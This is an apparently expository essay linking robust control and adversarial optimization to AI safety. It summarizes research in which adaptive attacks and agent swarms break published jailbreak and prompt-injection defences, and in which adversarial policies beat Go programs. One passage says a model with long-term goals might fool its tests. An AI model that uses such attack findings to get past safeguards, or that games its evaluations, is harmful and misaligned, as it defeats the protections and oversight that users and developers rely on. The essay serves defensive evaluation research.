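For the pole, suppose the cost is the sum of squared tilts and the pushes are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If the adversary shifts the mean of every push by $v$, the average tilt settles at $4v$, which adds $16v^2$ to the cost per step. The divergence is $v^2/2$ per step, so the penalty is $\lambda v^2/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 32, the added cost minus the penalty grows without limit as $v$ increases. This threshold is twice the square of the loop's gain, so the H-infinity controller, which minimizes that gain, has the lowest threshold.

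The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used robust control to describe households and governments that don't fully trust their models. A household that fears its income will grow more slowly than its model predicts saves more than the model alone would justify. To choose the penalty on departures from the nominal model, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one. For example, with 100 observations of a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, a statistician trying to tell a mean of 0.2 from a mean of 0 would be wrong 16% of the time, so it is reasonable to guard against such a shift, whereas a shift of 1 would be obvious. This method bases the penalty on evidence, but it doesn't cover changes that have yet to affect the data.

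### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's action in each state earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits this version to work published in 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

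The worst case is easy to compute if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. The best guaranteed value $V(s)$ of each state then satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a\pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma<1$ discounts the future. An algorithm can start with any values and apply this formula repeatedly, reducing the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$ each time. For convex rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time.

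Real uncertainties often affect several states at once. Suppose a drone flies out and back, and a wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other. The drone completes the outward leg with probability $p$ and the return leg with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible chance of a complete trip is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. A rectangular set allows the wind to be against the drone both ways, which gives a valid but overly pessimistic guarantee of $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, a quarter of the true worst case.

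Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents a proof in which a system moves between rooms and earns 1 whenever it is in the first room. The adversary sets the probability of using each door, but the probabilities of entering each room must add up to 1, so its choices in different rooms are linked. The adversary does best by sending the system through every other room once before returning it to the first, if the doors allow such a tour. Deciding whether they do is a known NP-complete problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in full generality, only rectangular sets allow the problem to be solved with a state-by-state formula.

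Learning can also help when the set is not convex. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random each time, which guarantees a return of 2.4 with $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that tries one action and remembers the result guarantees 4.3. If the set also contains all mixtures of the two possibilities, the adversary can make each action work half the time. The agent then has nothing useful to learn, and the guarantee falls to 2.4.

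### What guaranteed-safe AI takes from control

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) draws on control theory and software verification to propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. The proposal has three components, each with a counterpart in robust control.

| Guaranteed-safe AI | Purpose | Counterpart in robust control |
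|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain | Nominal model and limit on its error |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Stability or a limit on gain |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't | Small-gain theorem or a similar test |

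Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, so the world model should cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. They suggest representing people, who are too complex to predict, by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. This is an uncertainty set, and they cite Kosoy's work among the mathematics that could support it.

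A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this bound is 99% after 100 steps but 37% after 10,000, so a system that runs for a long time needs an extremely reliable model.

### Verified neural controllers

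Researchers have since verified neural networks that control small physical systems. Most use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing as the system moves. For the pole, $V=|x|$ works because it falls by 25% per step when there are no pushes. Neural networks can learn such functions, and a verifier then checks that these conditions hold for every state in a region.

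*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the region into pieces on which the learned Lyapunov function is linear, checks each piece, and uses any failures as new training examples. The table shows the combined training and verification time.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 seconds |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 53 minutes |
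| Epidemic model | 10 | No | 77 seconds |

For the arm, the proof covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. Two leading general-purpose verifiers failed to check the same Lyapunov function within an hour, while Hyperlyve took 143 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that this type of verification is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

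These are real proofs about neural networks, but the ones for the pendulum and the arm assume exact equations of motion. Doyle's fragile controllers were also provably stable under exact equations. To obtain a stated margin, the verifier has to include disturbances in the check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how. If each step reduces $V$ by a fraction $\kappa$ and the disturbance adds at most $\nu$, then a system that starts with $V$ at or below $\nu/\kappa$ stays within that limit. For the pole with pushes of at most 1, the limit is $1/0.25=4$.

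The model may be an approximation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test in which one neural network controls a quadrotor drone and a second approximates the physics of flight. A proof about this pair applies to a real drone only if someone separately bounds the second network's error. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a formal certificate for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a task with only three state variables.

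### Can anyone bound the error for an open-ended system?

No equations of motion describe an AI assistant that advises millions of people. Critics of the guaranteed-safe approach object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

They first point out that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. The guarantee then stays valid but may be too weak to be useful. No controller for the pole can tolerate every error of gain 1, so if the engineer can't rule out errors that large, the theory provides no guarantee. A set of human behaviours wide enough to be safe may likewise include some that make any useful AI system fail the test.

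Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Control theory gives a reason to doubt this. A controller with feedback can succeed with a poor model because it can correct its mistakes as it goes. A planner also needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, whereas a guarantee must cover every situation in the set. An AI system could therefore be dangerously competent without having a model good enough for a proof.

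Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies, but explicit assumptions are most useful when someone can test them. The X-29's engineers knew the frequency at which the frame began to bend, and they measured the stability margins in flight. Nobody knows how to make a comparable measurement for a model of how a society will respond to an AI system. Better automated provers wouldn't help, because a proof about an inaccurate model may not hold in the world.

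The objection is weaker for narrow tasks, where proofs need only a limited model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating software into a safer programming language with a proof that it still does the same thing, and building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and, if not, hand control to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. Stein found this kind of automatic enforcement missing at Chernobyl. It works only if the monitor detects the violation in time and there is a safe state to retreat to. A car can often pull over, but an AI system can't take back harmful advice it has already given.

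## Adversaries that adapt to the defence

An exact min-max guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the decision. If $x^*$ is the chosen decision and $t=\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\ell(x^*,z)$, then $\ell(x^*,z)\le t$ for every $z$ in the set, including one that the opponent picks after studying $x^*$. Even if the trucking company that reserves 110 for its 100 goods published its plan, no weights within the box would overload the truck.

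Attacks designed for a particular defence often break it. The developer's search may have missed the worst case, or the opponent may use an input outside the uncertainty set, as can happen with the substitute sets used to train language models. The developer's decision may also change the set. If play repeats, the opponent may learn from earlier rounds.

### Who moves last

In matching pennies, a defender chooses heads or tails and an attacker names a side. The defender loses 1 if the choices match and wins 1 if they differ.

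| What the players know | Defender's best choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The defender sees the attacker's choice | The other side | −1 |
| The attacker knows the defender's probabilities, but not the result of the draw | Heads half the time | 0 |
| The attacker sees the defender's coin | Either side | 1 |

Moving last is never a disadvantage in such games, because

$$\max_z\min_x\ell(x,z)\ \le\ \min_x\max_z\ell(x,z).$$

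A developer who adjusts a defence until it stops a fixed list of attacks is moving after the attacker. Once the defence is in use, the attacker moves last, so the loss can be much higher than it was in the tests.

If the defender chooses heads with probability $p$, an attacker who knows $p$ names the more likely side, and the expected loss is $|2p-1|$. This is 0.2 for $p=0.6$ and 0 for $p=0.5$. But randomizing doesn't always help. If the loss is convex in the decision and the set of decisions is convex, replacing a random decision with its average never raises the worst-case expected loss. In the earlier example with loss $(x-y)^2$, the worst-case expected loss is 1/2 if a coin toss decides between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and 1/4 if $x$ is always 1/2.

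Randomizing also helps little against an attacker who can retry freely and needs only one success. If the defender draws again before each attempt and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%.

### Sets that depend on the decision

Suppose a seller can charge any price $x$ up to 8, and mean demand is within 10 units of $100-10x$. At the current price of 3, the seller has found that mean demand is between 60 and 80. If the seller treats this range as fixed, worst-case revenue is $60x$, so a price of 8 seems to guarantee 480. But at that price mean demand is between 10 and 30, so revenue may be as low as 80. With the correct range for each price, worst-case revenue is $x(90-10x)$, and the best price is 4.5, which guarantees 202.5.

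Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, study the general problem

$$\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\Big\{f(x)+\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,Z)]\Big\},$$

where $f$ is a known cost, $h$ an uncertain one, and $\mathcal{P}(x)$ an ambiguity set that changes with the decision. For any given decision the inner problem is the usual one, so duality can still remove the adversary. Luo and Mehrotra derive the result for five kinds of set:

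- limits on moments and on the probability of each scenario
- limits on the mean vector and covariance matrix
- Wasserstein balls
- divergence balls
- sets based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions

The difficulty arises in the outer problem. In the dual for a divergence ball, for example, the term $\lambda r$ becomes $\lambda r(x)$, a product of two quantities that the decision-maker has to choose together. Such products are generally not convex. Luo and Mehrotra therefore turn to global optimization, which can be slow. They also cite a proof that robust linear programs can become NP-hard when the uncertainty set depends on the decision, even if the set is a polyhedron and the dependence is affine.

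### Predictions that change outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their framework has no adversary. Each model $\theta$ leads to a single distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and the aim is to minimize the performative risk,

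$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. If retraining converges, it produces a stable model, which is optimal for the distribution it induces. A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In an example from the paper, a feature $x$ is 1 or $-1$, the model predicts that a coin lands heads with probability $1/2+\theta x$, and the true probability is $1/2+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)x$. The table uses $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and squared loss.

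| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads for $x=1$ | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence, $\mu$ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest risk, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest risk is overconfident. Its extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

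Retraining works here. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Retraining fails if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. It then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time, like a matching-pennies player whose opponent sees the coin. Always predicting 1/2 would reduce the squared loss from 1 to 1/4.

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition for repeated retraining to converge. Suppose that changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the parameters or the data, and that the loss is strongly convex with curvature at least $\gamma$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining converges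 if this factor is below 1 and can fail to converge otherwise.

Given the same sensitivity limit $\varepsilon$, and ignoring sampling error, a Wasserstein ball around data collected under model $\theta_0$ contains the response to a new model $\theta$ if its radius is at least $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$. A fixed radius therefore guarantees protection only for models close to the old one. The limit $\varepsilon$ is also hard to know before people have encountered the new model.

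This framework also covers deliberate adaptation. If loan applicants adjust their applications to suit a bank's scoring rule, the rule with the lowest performative risk is the bank's best move in a game where it moves first. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to cases where some outcomes are never observed, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

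### Opponents with a memory

When play repeats, today's action can change what the opponent does tomorrow. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far. The usual regret over $T$ rounds compares the learner's actions $X_t$ with a fixed action $y$, but leaves the history unchanged:

$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\big].$$

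Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another. They propose policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(y,\dots,y).$$

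For example, suppose smugglers use a port only on the day after a day without inspections. Inspecting costs 0.3 per day, and a missed shipment costs 1. A port that always inspects has an ordinary regret of 0.3 per day, because no smugglers come and skipping any one inspection would have saved its cost. Its policy regret is zero, which is more sensible, because a port that never inspects loses about 1 per day. However, policy regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, so a learner with zero policy regret may still do worse than one that varies its actions. Inspecting every other day would cost just 0.15 per day, although this would last only until the smugglers noticed the pattern.

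No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, because whatever the learner does first, some opponent will punish it in every later round. Suppose the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the learner began with action A and 0 otherwise. A learner that begins with A half the time has an expected policy regret of about 500 over 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no later action changes the loss.

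Learning becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds and update only on the batch's average loss. The opponent's memory of the previous action then affects only the first $m$ rounds of each batch. With this batching, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as $\sqrt T$ has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the batches are about 100 rounds long and the policy regret is 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000 without batching.

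### Image classifiers and Go programs

Image classifiers provided the early evidence that defences need tests designed to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Some defences had only disabled the search for damaging inputs, which still existed. For example, if a classifier rounds its input first, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent does not move. An attacker can still find the damaging inputs by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation.

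Go is a cleaner test because its rules define every move an opponent can make. An attacker can't leave this set of moves, so a successful attack means training failed to find or correct a weakness inside it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Training these opponents, which lose to human amateurs, took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. In the most successful strategy, the cyclic attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it.

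*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the set of hand-made examples of cyclic positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. The second alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third was a new program built with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against each defended program. More search generally makes a program stronger, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 search steps per move.

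| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker as above | 4,096 | 4% |
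| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The added positions cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training against the defended program raised it to 92%, with 8% as much compute as the defence used. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea. People find the ring easy to defend against once they know about it.

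The nine-round defence offered some protection. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's compute, usually won at 512 steps but almost always lost at 4,096.

A later network looks more robust, but the test was weaker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network and reduced the rate of successful cyclic attacks from 70% to 24%. The test used 24 recorded games from the original attack research, so it cannot show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

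### Published defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain harmful answers, and others prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

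Attackers succeeded against one method 76% of the time when they did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did. Another method trained its detector with a min-max objective, but attackers still bypassed it in every case, so the objective alone does not protect a system if the search in training is too weak or too narrow. Automated attacks also fell short of the worst case. They succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.

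Research in 2026 found the same pattern, though sometimes with a smaller gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences for a small model, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), older attacks that people devised in a public competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But teams of AI agents that shared what they learned found successful attacks on even the most robust models tested. Every target was markedly less resistant to more capable attacking agents. The results describe the models alone, not the risk to users of a complete product, because the researchers switched off the protections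 outside the Gemini models and counted harmless but unrelated actions as failures.

Protections outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but an ordinary software filter that checked each answer before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed rules that limit which actions a model can take. The rules reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with the rules in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack was a single hand-written one, tested on one small model, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

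Such rules can restore the guarantee from the start of this section. Developers can often list the actions a model may take, even though nobody can list every text that might mislead it. If the rules check every action, the harm is at most that of the worst permitted action, whatever the model has read. That action may still do serious harm. For example, an assistant with permission to send email might send private data to the wrong person. Narisetty and colleagues note that most such systems handle leaks of this kind poorly.

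The adversary that adapts may be the trained model itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that a model with long-term goals might try to fool its tests if it understood its situation.

### Attack cost, detection and rapid response

Defenders can reply that a system doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. It may be enough if attacks cost more than they earn, or if someone stops them before they do much damage.

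The Go experiments give this reply some support. All three defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them. Nasr and colleagues object that a barrier that a cluster of processors can overcome in 24 hours is not comparable to the security of cryptography. They are right, but they set out to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much compute it would take. Whether a day of computing deters an attacker depends on how much the attacker would gain from a successful attack.

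Success rates per attempt can be misleading if attackers can keep trying. According to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because some targets were much harder to attack than others.

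Detection can change these odds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and the defender notices 20% of failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.2}\approx4.8\%,$$

whereas without detection a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. But the calculation fails if the attacker can open a new account or practise on a copy, which anyone can do when a model's weights are public.

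A quick repair limits how long an attack is useful, but only if the repair also stops close variants. In February 2024, the developer of KataGo added positions from two newly discovered attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that won 56% of games against the May version.

To support the defenders' case, researchers would have to measure how the success rate of attackers who know the defence rises with their spending. They would also have to measure how often defenders detect people trying to avoid notice, and how many legitimate users they block by mistake. They would need to test repairs against newly developed attacks as well as the one that prompted them. The experiments above provide little evidence about detection or response times, because they mainly test whether an attack exists. For harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous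 design, the most important figure is the chance of a first success, which a faster repair does not reduce.
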